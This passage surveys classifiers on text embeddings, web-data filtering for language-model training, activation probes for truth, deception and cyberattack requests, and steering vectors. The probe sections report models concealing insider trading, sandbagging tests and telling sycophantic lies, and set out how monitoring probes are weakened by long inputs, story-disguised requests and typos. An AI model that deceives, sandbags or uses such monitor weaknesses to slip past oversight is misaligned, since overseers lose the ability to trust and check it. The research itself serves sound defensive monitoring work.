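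*Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (2026) compares linear classifiers on a frozen text encoder with fine-tuning the whole network. The linear classifiers were 0.3 to 6.3 percentage points less accurate on ten datasets. The gaps were small for news topics (0.3 and 1.8 points) and largest for short opinion texts, including film and product reviews (5 to 6 points).

In retrieval, an embedding model processes the query and each document separately, while the language models in this test read the whole collection together with the query. That was possible only because the collections had 82 to 415 documents. For larger collections, El Assadi and colleagues used embeddings to select a shortlist and a language model to reorder it. On BRIGHT, a test of searches that require reasoning, this raised nDCG@10 from 22.3 to 35.1 out of 100. On BEIR, which contains more ordinary searches, the best embedding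 model scored 63.1 alone, and no combination with a re-ranker scored higher.

### Choosing training data for language models

Developers use the same pattern to choose web pages for training a new language model. Web collections are usually too large to run an existing language model on every page.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one of the best-known filters, FineWeb-Edu. Llama 3 70B scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with instructions to focus on school-level knowledge. The developers then fitted a linear regression to 410,000 of these scores, using embeddings from a frozen model with about 110 million parameters as input, and kept pages whose predicted score rounded to at least 3. On the other 50,000 pages, the filter had an F1 of 82% against decisions based on Llama's scores. Applying it to 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors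 and left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9%.

To measure the effect of filtering, the developers trained two 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each, one on the filtered text and one on the unfiltered. Filtering raised the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. The filtered text contained more on education and history and less on business, entertainment and travel, and the model trained on it was worse at predicting text from Reddit and other general web sources.

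Training the whole encoder can produce a more accurate filter than training only a final linear layer on a frozen model. It worked better in preliminary tests for *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), which classifies individual lines of web pages.

fastText filters are simpler still. They average learned vectors for a document's words and short word sequences and apply a linear classifier to the average, learning the vectors and the weights together. For *DataComp-LM* (2024), the positive examples were synthetic instructions with answers and popular answers from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. The negatives were ordinary web pages, and the filter kept the top 10%. Using word pairs as well as single words changed the trained models' benchmark scores by a point or less, so most of the useful signal seems to lie in vocabulary. *GneissWeb* (2025) cites the DataComp-LM result that such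 a filter can outperform asking a language model whether each document is helpful.

This filter measures how much a page resembles a well-written answer to a question, which isn't the same as quality. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a competing method, objects that the results depend on a hand-picked reference set.

Even resemblance isn't quite the right description. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied filters that use logistic regression on sentence embeddings. An ideal classifier of this kind ranks a page by the ratio

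(frequency in the reference set) / (frequency on the web)

Suppose one kind of page makes up 30% of both the reference set and the web, while another makes up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The ratios of reference share to web share are 1 and 20, so the filter ranks the second kind higher even though it is much rarer in the reference set.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on text selected by progressively stricter filters. Accuracy on science questions generally rose with strictness, but past a certain level most of the models got worse at predicting the reference set itself. Filtering seems to help mainly by removing typical web pages, many of which are noisy.

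They also report that a model trained on filtered data can beat one trained directly on the reference set, by 53.8% to 50.1%. However, the reference set was also web text, the top 20% according to an earlier filter, and the winning model used the top 1% from a second round of filtering. The experiment therefore shows that a second, stricter round helps, but not that filtered web pages are better than an equally large collection chosen by people.

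Filters based on embeddings also respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 to 7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance, a large change for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the text. Some of the change may reflect real improvement, since rewriting can make a page clearer and so more useful for learning.

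Some of the error comes from the labels rather than the classifier. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to score 100 pages using the same instructions as Llama, and the people's scores averaged 0.77 points lower. These were pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for typical pages. But with a cut-off at 3 on a five-point scale, even a smaller bias in the labels would let many extra pages through, and a classifier that reproduced the labels perfectly would let the same pages through.

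## Classifying from a language model's internal activations

The filters in the previous section run a separate embedding model on every text. If a language model is already processing the text, as in a chatbot, a probe can reuse that model's activations and adds very little computation. Activations may also contain information that is missing from the model's reply. Researchers have therefore used probes to look for false statements, deception and requests for help with cyberattacks.

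Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers, so a 100-token prompt gives 3,200 activations of 4,096 numbers each. Anyone building a probe has to choose which of these to use and how to combine them.

### Layers, tokens and probe size

Middle layers are usually a good starting point. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a language model's answers were correct. Most layers worked about equally well when the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions. On other datasets, the early and final layers did much worse than the middle ones.

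In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found instead that, in 11 models, hyperplanes separated abstracts from different sciences, such as physics and computer science, most cleanly in the last layers. But this only measures how well a hyperplane can split a given set of abstracts, which is weak evidence of how well that hyperplane would separate other kinds of text.

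Many probes use only the activation at a text's last token, since it can draw on everything before it. The main alternative is to average activations over tokens, which transferred better to different tasks in tests by Stacey and colleagues. They measured how much the average quality of the answers improves as one discards those the probe rates least reliable, with 1 for the best possible order and 0 for a random order. On familiar datasets, probes scored 0.57 using the last token of the reply and 0.58 using the average over the reply. When the training data came from a different task, such as summarisation instead of question answering, the scores were 0.09 for the last token and 0.25 for the average. Including the question's tokens in the average lowered its scores to 0.33 on familiar datasets and 0.06 when the training task was different.

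For a linear probe, averaging the activations and averaging the scores give the same result, because w·(x₁ + x₂)/2 = (w·x₁ + w·x₂)/2. This isn't true of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries. Larger probes don't reliably transfer better to new datasets. Stacey and colleagues found little difference between designs on such datasets, except that linear probes could do substantially worse with some training procedures.

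### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied simple statements such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada" in three sizes of Llama 2. They first looked for the activations that affect whether the model treats a statement as true. They gave the model a few labelled examples, followed by the Chicago statement and the words "This statement is:". Then they ran the model on the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, and recorded how far each copy moved the model towards answering "TRUE".

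Three groups of activations mattered. One was over the city's name, and another was at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The third was over the last word of the statement and its full stop, which suggests that the model summarises the statement there. Marks and Tegmark used the activation over the full stop for their probes, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model.

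Their probe is the difference between the mean activations for true statements and for false ones. They added the covariance correction from discriminant analysis when testing on new statements from the training dataset, and used the plain difference on other datasets. In the two larger models, the plain difference was about as accurate on other datasets as logistic regression. Probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were over 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. In the smallest model, the difference of means did worse than the other methods, and all the probes transferred less well.

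A probe like this could be detecting probable text instead of true text. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on nonfactual passages that ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. These probes worked on the Spanish statements, where truth and log probability correlate at 0.95. They did worse than chance on some datasets where probable statements tend to be false. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. The truth probes therefore capture more than probability. But all the statements were uncontroversial, so the experiments can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

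### Why negation breaks a truth probe

A probe trained only on affirmative statements often fails on statements with "not" in them. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the negated versions to the training data helped, and Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained why. They approximated each activation as

a ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for the statement's dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is a general truth direction. The vector t_P points from false to true for affirmative statements, but from true to false for negated ones.

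The difference of means is then 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. Suppose we use t_G + t_P, the affirmative direction, to score negated statements. The gap between the average scores of true and false statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two vectors are equally long, the gap is zero and the probe is no better than guessing. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks negated statements backwards. Adding the two differences of means cancels t_P and leaves 4t_G, so giving affirmative and negated statements equal weight fixes the problem. The earlier "royal women" example also had an interaction that only balanced examples could remove.

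The formula also fits what Marks and Tegmark saw in the 13-billion-parameter model. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later layers, and aligned in still later ones. This would happen if t_P dominated at first and t_G gradually overtook it.

Bürger and colleagues fitted both vectors by least squares to activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 across affirmative and negated statements. On topics left out of the training data, t_P had an AUROC near 1 for affirmative statements and near 0 for negated ones, as expected from the formula. The general direction also worked on German statements and on statements joined by "and" or "or", though the training data included none of these. A classifier built from these directions detected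 the model's own lies in more realistic scenarios with 94% accuracy.

### From false statements to deception

Detecting deception is different from detecting false statements, because a model can process a false statement without trying to deceive anyone, and it can mislead someone with true ones. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes for deception on Llama 3.3 70B, using instructions to be honest or dishonest, or simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested whether the probes detected when the model was concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive ones. At that threshold, it would still raise about 10,000 false alarms in a million ordinary replies.

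Later tests showed that such probes miss some kinds of lying. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the same model with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four and also worked on some existing deception tests.

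Probes trained on other kinds of truth did badly on two new datasets, with AUROCs of only about 0.55. The first dataset contains sycophantic lies. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a user's biography in the prompt, such as that of a mathematics PhD who believed the answer was A. They collected the cases in which the model switched to the user's answer. For the second dataset, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as a lie.

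The labels in the second dataset are debatable, since many people wouldn't call a true statement a lie. But reversed labels can't fully explain the result, because a probe that detected only factual truth would get nearly every comparison backwards and have an AUROC near 0. A score close to 0.5 suggests that the instruction also changed how the activations related to truth.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did about as well on each dataset as the best probe for that dataset. So one direction works for all of them, although training on any single kind of truth doesn't find it. There are also directions that work only for particular kinds of truth. After the team removed four general directions from the activations, probes trained on one kind of truth still worked on that kind, but their accuracy on the others fell towards chance.

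The training that turns a language model into a chatbot seems to make sycophantic lies harder for factual truth probes to detect. Ying and colleagues found that these probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B, which has not had this training, and 0.62 in the chat version. Even 0.74 is too low for reliable monitoring, so a probe meant to detect sycophancy should be trained on examples of it.

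### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

Google DeepMind has tried to use probes to stop people from misusing its Gemini models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is difficult because harmless questions can look very similar to harmful ones, such as a student's question about how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach.

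The training data consisted of short prompts and conversations with several turns. The test data also included very long inputs, mostly computer code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and others contained an attack request at the start, at the end or before the last block of code.

A linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens can hardly detect such a request. Suppose the 200 tokens of an attack score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 250-token prompt, the average is 3.8, but in a 900,000-token prompt it is −0.999. The team compared several ways of combining the tokens:

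- A moving average updates a running score at each token, E_j = ½w·x_j + ½E_{j−1}, and takes the highest value it reaches.
- An attention probe first passes each activation through a small MLP, giving y_j, and then averages the scores v·y_j with weights proportional to exp(q·y_j). It learns both q and v, so it can give more weight to suspicious tokens.
- MultiMax takes the highest v·y_j anywhere in the input, using several learned vectors v and adding up the results.
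- A rolling attention probe computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest.

Attention alone doesn't prevent long prompts from diluting the signal of an attack. If each attack token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, 200 of them make up 97% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 3% in a 900,000-token prompt. Taking the maximum score across windows of tokens avoids this dilution but gives long prompts more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each ten-token window had a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, the 90,000 separate windows in a 900,000-token prompt would trigger a false alarm about 9% of the time.

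The table shows the results. In the disguised attacks, a language model had rewritten the request as part of a story. The overall error also covers short prompts and known tricks for getting past safeguards, and it weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
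|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 3.5% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 2.4% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Rolling attention | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

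The moving average finds nearly all the long attacks, but it also flags 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Rolling attention, which the team selected for further experiments, makes few errors of either kind on long inputs, even without long training examples. Training an attention probe on long inputs works slightly better but costs 22 times as much.

An automated search produced another probe with a similar overall error, 2.5%. Starting from an attention probe, a language model repeatedly rewrote the code of the best designs and tried about 2,500 variants. The differences between the best few probes were not statistically significant.

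Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error in Kramár and colleagues' main results, although they write that one version of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models they tested. The probes' main advantage is their cost, which is more than 10,000 times lower. They also work well in a cascade, where Flash checks only the prompts the probe is uncertain about. Sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone, though the error bars were wide.

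None of these classifiers is secure against a determined attacker. Rolling attention missed 42% of the disguised attacks, and Flash missed 21%. Google has still put cyber-misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the design. The error rates in the table come from research probes and specially constructed test sets, so the deployed probes may do better or worse on real traffic.

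### New datasets and typing errors

Long inputs are just one way in which new data can differ from the training data. Stacey and colleagues tested probes on progressively less familiar data. They kept the number of training examples constant and changed only their source. The table gives results for a small MLP on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using the scale on which 1 is the best possible order and 0 a random one:

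| Source of the training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| The test dataset itself | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Many other datasets, from the same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

A simple alternative is to rank answers by the probability the model assigned to them. This needs no training and scored 0.57 on short answers. The probe therefore helps only when it has training data from the test dataset. On long answers, the model's probabilities were useless, with a score of −0.01.

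These results depend on how the answers are judged. The table uses an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model judged the answers instead, the short-answer score fell from 0.68 to 0.48 with training data from several datasets in a different task, a smaller drop than in the table.

Stacey and colleagues also combined the two methods, giving more weight to the model's probabilities the further an activation lies from the training data. For Llama's short answers, the combination scored at least 0.57 in every setting. It didn't help with long answers, because neither method worked on unfamiliar data.

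A few typing errors can mislead a probe. Llama 3.1 8B still answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of "Crance", but the typo changes its activations. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a linear probe to detect malicious prompts from the last token of the user's message. They made about three small edits to each test message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or replacing a question mark with a full stop. With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of malicious prompts detected fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own.

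A typo rotated the activation at the mistyped token by 43 to 56 degrees on average in three models. The effect shrank to less than 15% of its original size within about ten tokens, so a typo near the end of a message is a serious problem for a probe that uses only the last token. Replacing the linear probe with an MLP at the same token didn't help, but averaging over the last 16 tokens cut the loss from 12 percentage points to 0.9.

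Averaging over tokens works less well when errors occur throughout the text. With a typo in every second word, an MLP averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, compared with 6.9 for the linear probe on the last token and about 4 for attention and MultiMax probes.

David and colleagues found a better fix for the last-token probe. They added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the user's message, took the activation at the end of the passage, and discarded the passage before the model replied. The probe, retrained on these activations, detected 99.3% of malicious prompts without typos and 98.7% of those with typos.

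These detection rates come from random splits of 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets, so the probe had seen prompts from the same sources during training. David and colleagues also tested their probes on each dataset after training them on the other 28. Average AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe design. This average covers only seven datasets, because each of the other 22 contains only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. On the same seven, the linear probe detected an average of 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

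The 22 single-class datasets probably explain much of the drop. In a random split, a probe can label a prompt from one of these datasets correctly just by detecting which dataset it came from. One of the harmless datasets, APIGen-MT, contains long conversations in which a model uses software tools. When David and colleagues held it out of training, all five probe designs flagged more than 97% of its prompts as malicious.

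### Predicting whether a probe will transfer

One might expect a probe to transfer if it points in nearly the same direction as a probe trained on the new data. Ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to this, because it counts every coordinate equally, including those that hardly vary. In the truthfulness study, Ying and colleagues found that most of the variation lay along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. They therefore weighted the cosine between an old probe w_a and a new probe w_b by the covariance matrix Σ of the new data:

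w_a·Σw_b / √((w_a·Σw_a)(w_b·Σw_b))

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. For example, suppose the probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the data's two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is −0.8, which suggests that the probes give opposing scores. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83, because both scores depend mostly on the first coordinate.

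A linear fit on the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in the old probes' AUROCs on the new data (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) repeated the test on three models and 24 datasets, which covered truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. R² was above 0.93 in every condition for the weighted cosine and as low as 0.06 for the ordinary one.

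They also explained why the relationship is nearly linear. Let s be the distance between the two class averages along the old probe's direction, measured in within-class standard deviations. If the classes are equally common and their scores are normally distributed, then

AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. If the new probe separates the classes very well, the weighted cosine is close to s/√(4 + s²). The two quantities rise together:

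| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The result is less surprising given that, for two equally common classes, s/√(4 + s²) is also the correlation between the old probe's scores and the true labels. If a new probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores can nearly substitute for the labels, so the old probe's agreement with the new one is almost the same as its agreement with the labels.

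The relationship is weaker for a difference of means, with an R² of 0.79. The theory assumes the new probe is close to the discriminant direction, and a difference of means can be far from it. The line also fits less well if the classes are unbalanced or hard to separate.

Computing the weighted cosine requires labelled examples from the new data to train the second probe. Anyone with those labels can measure the old probe's AUROC directly, so the method is more useful for understanding a failure than for forecasting one. Ying and colleagues suggest finding the second direction without labels, which would make real forecasts possible, but they leave this to future work.

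### Lost information or a changed relationship

When a probe fails on new data, training a second probe on labelled examples of that data, with the same layer and tokens, can help explain why. If the second probe works on held-out examples, the information is still in those activations, but its relationship to them has changed. If it also fails, the information may be missing from those activations, or a linear probe may be unable to extract it. Trying other layers, tokens or probe designs can help to tell which.

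Most of the failures with truth and uncertainty occur because the relationship between activations and labels changes from one dataset to another. Ying and colleagues reached AUROCs above 0.95 on every dataset, including sycophantic lies, when they trained and tested on the same dataset. Stacey and colleagues likewise found that linear probes could predict correctness when they trained a separate probe for each dataset. In such cases, adding examples of the new kind to the training data may be enough to find a direction that works for both the old and new kinds.

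However, affirmative and negated statements need not share a truth direction. If t_G were zero in the formula for negated statements, the truth direction would reverse whenever a statement contained "not". A linear probe that ranked affirmative statements correctly would rank false negated statements above true ones. A classifier would have to detect the negation first and use a different direction for each kind of statement.

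In the Gemini tests, the mean linear probe missed 99.1% of the long attacks because averaging the scores lost the information. The moving-average probe, which uses the same weights but combines the scores differently, missed 1.7%. The activations at individual tokens therefore still contained the information needed to detect the attacks.

Typing errors seem to involve both problems. When David and colleagues retrained the linear probe on messages with random errors, still using the last token, detection of malicious prompts rose from 85.4% to 93.8%. This recovered about 70% of the loss, so much of the information was still at that token. Moving the probe to the end of the added passage raised detection to 98.7%, which suggests that some of the remaining information was easier to read a few tokens later. The comparison isn't exact because the training errors differed from those in the test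 and the added passage also improved detection on clean messages.

Sometimes a probe fails on new data only because its threshold is wrong. An MLP that David and colleagues tested had an average AUROC of 0.84 on the seven held-out datasets when they scored each one separately, but 0.75 when they pooled the prompts. The MLP often ranked prompts well within a dataset, but a high score for one dataset could be ordinary for another. A separate threshold for each source would help, and setting one takes far fewer labelled examples than training a new probe.

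## Steering a language model with a difference vector

Steering adds a vector to a language model's activations at one layer while the model generates text, which changes the input to the later layers. The vector is often the same difference of means that a probe uses, but a probe reads the activations without changing them. Steering doesn't change the model's weights or add anything to the prompt. Its effect varies a lot between behaviours and between prompts, and adding a vector that works well for detecting a concept may hardly change the output.

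### From contrast pairs to a steering vector

Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition in 2023, which makes a steering vector from a single pair of short prompts. For instance, they subtracted GPT-2 XL's activations for "Hate" from its activations for "Love" and added a multiple of the difference at layer 6 while the model continued a new prompt. One pair is quick to try, but anything peculiar to its two prompts also goes into the vector. The team searched for about an hour without finding a pair that made the model write in French.

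Contrastive activation addition, a method from Rimsky and colleagues, averages over many pairs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, give the procedure in detail. To make a model more patient, for example, we would:

1. Write a few hundred questions with two possible answers, such as whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week, and assign the letters A and B to the answers at random.
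2. Run the model twice on each question, once with the letter of the patient answer filled in and once with the letter of the impatient one, and record the activation at that letter at one layer.
3. Subtract the impatient activation from the patient one and average the differences over all the questions.
4. Add the average difference, v, to the activations at the same layer while the model responds to a new prompt, so that a becomes a + λv, where λ is the strength.
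5. Try several layers and strengths on validation questions and keep the best.

The two runs on a question differ only in a letter, so the difference between their activations reflects both patience and whether the letter is "A" or "B". Assigning the letters at random makes the letter differences cancel in the average. With λ = 1, steering moves the average impatient activation onto the average patient one, so 1 is a natural starting strength.

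Tan and colleagues found that, for many behaviours, steering worked best at layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B Chat and at layer 21 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Using more than about 100 pairs usually changes the vector's direction little. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun compared vectors from small samples with vectors from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

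### Why a good classifier can steer badly

Logistic regression and discriminant analysis often classify better than the difference of means, but their weights also cancel noise. Adding those weights to an activation to steer the model therefore changes things that have nothing to do with the concept.

The earlier example with correlated coordinates shows how. The difference of means was (2, 0), and the discriminant direction was (1, −0.8). Suppose the first coordinate is praise plus 0.8 times informality, and the second is informality alone.

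Suppose we want to raise praise by 2. Adding (2, 0) does this and leaves informality unchanged. To get the same increase along the discriminant direction, we have to add about (1.22, −0.98), since 1.22 + 0.8 × 0.98 ≈ 2. This lowers informality by about one standard deviation, so the steered text would be more favourable but also noticeably more formal.

In general, multiplying the discriminant weights by the within-class covariance Σ gives m₊ − m₋, the difference between the class means. Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a classifier trained on brain recordings can give a large weight to a sensor that picks up no signal, only noise that it shares with another sensor, so a map of the weights doesn't show where the signal is. They recommended multiplying the weights by the data's covariance before interpreting them.

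### A worst-case argument for the difference of means

In the example, we assumed we know how the coordinates relate to praise and informality. Usually we don't, and the model may also represent praise differently from how we defined it in our labels. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proved that the difference of means is the safest choice in this situation.

Suppose the model computes a linear score for the concept, β·x + c, from an activation x, with β unknown. The main assumption is weak, requiring only that this score predict our labels better than a constant would. We measure this with a convex loss that falls as the score moves towards the correct label, such as the usual loss for logistic regression.

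Let δ be the difference of means, m₊ − m₋. Then β·δ must be positive. If it were zero or negative, the model's average score would be no higher on our positive examples than on our negative ones. Replacing every score with its class average can't increase a convex loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average can't increase it either, because this raises the positives' score and lowers the negatives', or leaves both unchanged. Every item now has the same score, so the model's loss was no lower than that of a constant score, which contradicts the assumption.

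Adding a vector u to the activation changes the model's score by β·u. This change is positive for every β that satisfies the assumption if u points along δ, but for any other direction, some permitted β makes it negative. For example, if δ = (2, 0), the assumption permits β = (1, −2), up to the length of β, because β·δ = 2. Steering this model along u = (0.8, 0.6) changes its score by 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which is the wrong way, while steering it along (1, 0) changes the score by +1.

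The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. It also requires the true class means, which in practice we estimate from a sample. The argument for using the difference of means applies only when we don't know β, because if we did, the most efficient direction would be β itself.

The strongest assumption is that the model uses the concept linearly. If its final answer also depended linearly on the activation, adding the same vector would shift the answer by the same amount for every prompt. In experiments, the shift varies widely between prompts.

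### Behaviours and prompts that steer the wrong way

Tan and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most about an AI model's personality and opinions. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured the difference between the model's logits (raw scores) for the wanted and unwanted answers, then fitted a straight line to this difference against strength. They call the slope steerability, and it is positive if the vector works as intended.

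The slope varied widely between behaviours and between questions about the same behaviour. On several datasets, steering moved the model away from the wanted answer on almost half of the questions. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would do the same on about half, so these vectors were close to useless for steering the model toward the wanted answer.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters when they built the vectors, but steering still often worked better when the wanted answer had a particular letter, and that letter differed between datasets. Vectors also tended to work better when the wanted answer was "Yes" than when it was "No". Balancing removes the letters from the average difference, but the model can still respond differently to the same vector when the letters change.

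Tan and colleagues then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too, though less strongly on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly in both settings. That is a drawback, since people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

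Braun repeated the multiple-choice test on 36 of these behaviours with Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all the questions, and the share for a single behaviour ranged from 3% to 50%.

He also tried seven formats for the contrast pairs, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. None was clearly better than the rest. On the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, the logit difference rose by an average of 2.12 to 3.15, depending on the format, which multiplies the odds of the wanted answer by about 8 to 23. It still moved the wrong way on 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions. On the six hardest behaviours, it moved the wrong way on about half.

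The vectors from different kinds of pairs for a single behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that steering often fails because of how the model represents a behaviour, and that rewriting the prompts won't fix it.

### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun found that two properties of the contrast pairs correlated significantly with larger steering effects and with fewer questions moving the wrong way. The first is how closely the individual differences agree with their average, measured by cosine similarity as for the word offsets earlier. The second is how far apart the two classes lie along the steering vector, measured in standard deviations.

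The individual differences were about twice as long as their average for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel when averaged. If the differences for a behaviour are all equally long, their average cosine with the steering vector is one divided by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and less than 0.25 for the hardest. Even 0.5 is not very high, perhaps because half of the differences include "A" minus "B" and the other half "B" minus "A".

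Agreement between the differences is useful for comparing behaviours, but increasing it doesn't necessarily improve steering. When Braun put an instruction before each question and left the answer blank, the differences agreed so well that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector. Those vectors steered no better than the others, probably because every pair contained the same two instructions, so much of the agreement came from the instructions.

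Good separation along a direction other than the difference of means is also weaker evidence that a behaviour can be steered. For one behaviour that was hard to steer, the classes overlapped along the difference of means, yet discriminant analysis separated them completely. With only 1,000 activations of 4,096 coordinates each, it could probably have separated random groups too.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a test that needs no contrast pairs. A language model normally applies its output vectors only to the final layer's activation. The logit lens, an older technique, applies them to an earlier layer's activation to see which word the model would choose if it stopped there. Billa measures how often this gives the correct next word at each layer and calls this rate linear accessibility.

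Across five models and 24 binary concepts, a concept's highest accessibility at any layer predicted how far steering could raise the probability of a target word, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and 0.91. The concept of which of two continents a place belongs to had an accessibility of about 0.7, and steering raised the target word's probability by 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B. Concepts involving odd and even numbers mostly had an accessibility below 0.05, and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

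Billa also trained a small neural network at each layer to recover the correct word, and used it to sort layers into three cases:

| Network recovers the word | Logit lens recovers the word | Expected result of steering |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing works, because the layer doesn't yet represent the answer |
| Yes | No | The difference of means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| Yes | Yes | The difference of means works |

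The middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, were in the second row for all five kinds of factual question that Billa examined. Adding a vector for Paris at layer 13 had no effect, but adding one at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". A logistic regression probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where to steer.

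The correlations are high partly because many concepts had an accessibility near zero and could not be steered. Including these concepts doesn't help anyone choose among the rest. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 on three of the models but only about 0.5 on Gemma 2 2B and another small model. Across questions with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

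Some failures had other causes. Gender had an accessibility of 0.5 but hardly responded to steering. Billa thinks this is because "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left it little room to rise. Steering at the layer with the highest accessibility came close to the best possible result for four of the five kinds of factual question, but for geography it achieved only 0.1% of the best possible result.

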